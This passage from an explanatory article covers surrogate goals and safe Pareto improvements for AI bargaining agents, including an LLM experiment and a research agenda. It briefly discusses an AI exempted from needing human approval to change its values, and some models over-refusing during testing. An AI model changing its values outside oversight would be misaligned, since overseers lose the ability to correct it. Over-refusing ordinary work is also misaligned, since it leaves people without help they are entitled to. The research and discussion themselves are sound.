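Threats can cause damage even when the side making them would rather not carry them out. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an added goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. For example, he could tell it to object to Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as to her spending it on the advertisements.

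Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, and the advertisements would do $500 of damage to Bob. Alice still loses $100 if the agent refuses, but Bob's average loss from threats that Alice carries out falls from $200 to zero.

The agent has to care about the two threats equally. If it gave in to the burning threat only 30% of the time, Alice would do better to threaten Bob's business instead. If it gave in 90% of the time, Alice would gain more from making threats and might make more of them.

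But if the agent responds to both threats in the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for her. For example, the agent could take a threat to burn $95 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann first published the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describing the added goal as a "honeypot" for threats. Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but that would leave Alice worse off, and she might try to commit to her threat first. A surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, so she has no reason to oppose it.

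Alice still has to believe that the agent cares about burned money. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information is another difficulty, because neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. If Alice secretly has an advertising agency that would run the campaign for $20, burning $100 is a poor substitute for her.

Bob should also adopt the surrogate goal before he decides how firmly his agent will bargain. If he decides afterwards, he may make it more stubborn because he knows that Alice's threats can no longer hurt him. Alice would then do better to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten his business.

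### Can a language model follow a surrogate goal?

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios used, and the researchers checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost.

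They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps** use separate conversations with the model. It first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
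- **Three steps with a trained translator** use a model that the researchers fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step methods have an advantage over the simple prompt because their final conversation doesn't mention burned money or surrogate goals. A model that knows the threat is harmless might refuse more often, and the surrogate goal would then fail.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat after it. They squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. For example, if a model gave in to the ordinary threat 40% of the time and to the surrogate threat 50% of the time, the squared difference is 0.01.

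Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt was much less accurate. This order was the same for every model compared. But with GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite threats.

A surrogate goal should affect how an agent responds to threats and nothing else. Bob doesn't want his agent, for example, to campaign against an art project that burns banknotes. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they couldn't. Fine-tuning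 changed them by about 9 points.

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on scores. The researchers favour the three-step method because it works almost as well as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects.

All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models are now old too. Newer models may follow a simple prompt well enough to make the more complicated methods unnecessary. They may also be capable enough to suspect that somebody has rewritten the threat they are reading.

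We also don't know how often newer models give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust their prompts because some models seemed never to give in. A surrogate goal is easy to give such a model but less useful, since Alice gains little by threatening it. Other models gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers prompted them not to.

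A larger gap is that nobody in the experiment played Alice. The results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a rival would believe this and choose the harmless threat. A more informative experiment would let other agents choose their own threats and measure how much they extract and how much damage they do. Real agents could also do more than give in or refuse. Bob's agent might run its own advertisements to answer Alice's, for example, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

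### What could prevent AI systems from using these methods?

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, since everyone gains from them. But it thinks early decisions by AIs or their developers could rule these improvements out. Its April 2026 research agenda describes several ways this could happen.

An agent in a commitment race may hastily bind itself to carry out a threat whatever its rival offers. If the commitment has no exception for harmless substitutes, the agent can't accept one later.

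Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center worries that such an AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to ask, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human. But the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and an AI with bad aims could misuse it. Developers could avoid much of this problem by approving a surrogate goal in advance.

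A rival may distrust a demand that an agent raised because it expected a fallback to be available. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival accepts a fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. The rival can't lower the demand by refusing, so accepting the fallback doesn't weaken its position, but it still faces a higher demand because the agent expected a fallback. Researchers disagree about whether rivals would or should object to this.

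The Center plans to test whether current models make mistakes that could rule out these methods. Its evaluations will look for models that:

- recommend irreversible commitments that leave no room for a fallback;
- fail to suggest a fallback when one would clearly help;
- misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, even with a definition in front of them;
- reject one because of a clear mistake about the other side's incentives;
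- claim certainty about questions that experts still dispute;
- make a high-stakes commitment without using the time they have to look for alternatives.

The tests will start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. The Center also wants to see whether reading material on the subject improves models' behaviour. So far, it says only that current models seem mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas. It warns that training against such mistakes could backfire, for example by making agents delay commitments that would have supported a fallback.

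### Why the talks still fail

None of these methods brings the two sides' demands closer together. In the first example, both agents still insist on 6 of the 10 hours, and the contest leaves 8 hours unused. They lose much less than they would in a fight, but each gets only 1 hour on average, whereas an equal split would have given each 5. Alice can still force Bob out of the market, and if his agent refuses, she burns $100.

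Because these methods leave the demands unchanged, agents that disagree about fairness can accept them. For example, an agent that favours Nash's rule and one that favours Kalai and Smorodinsky's can accept the same fallback while each keeps its own rule.

Agents must also arrange the fallback before they need it. The agents on Anthropic's server had no chance to do this because they fought before they bargained. Whoever runs a shared server could set up a fallback for agents, such as a script with sole control over deployment. If two agents kept replacing each other's work, the script would freeze both versions and choose one at random.
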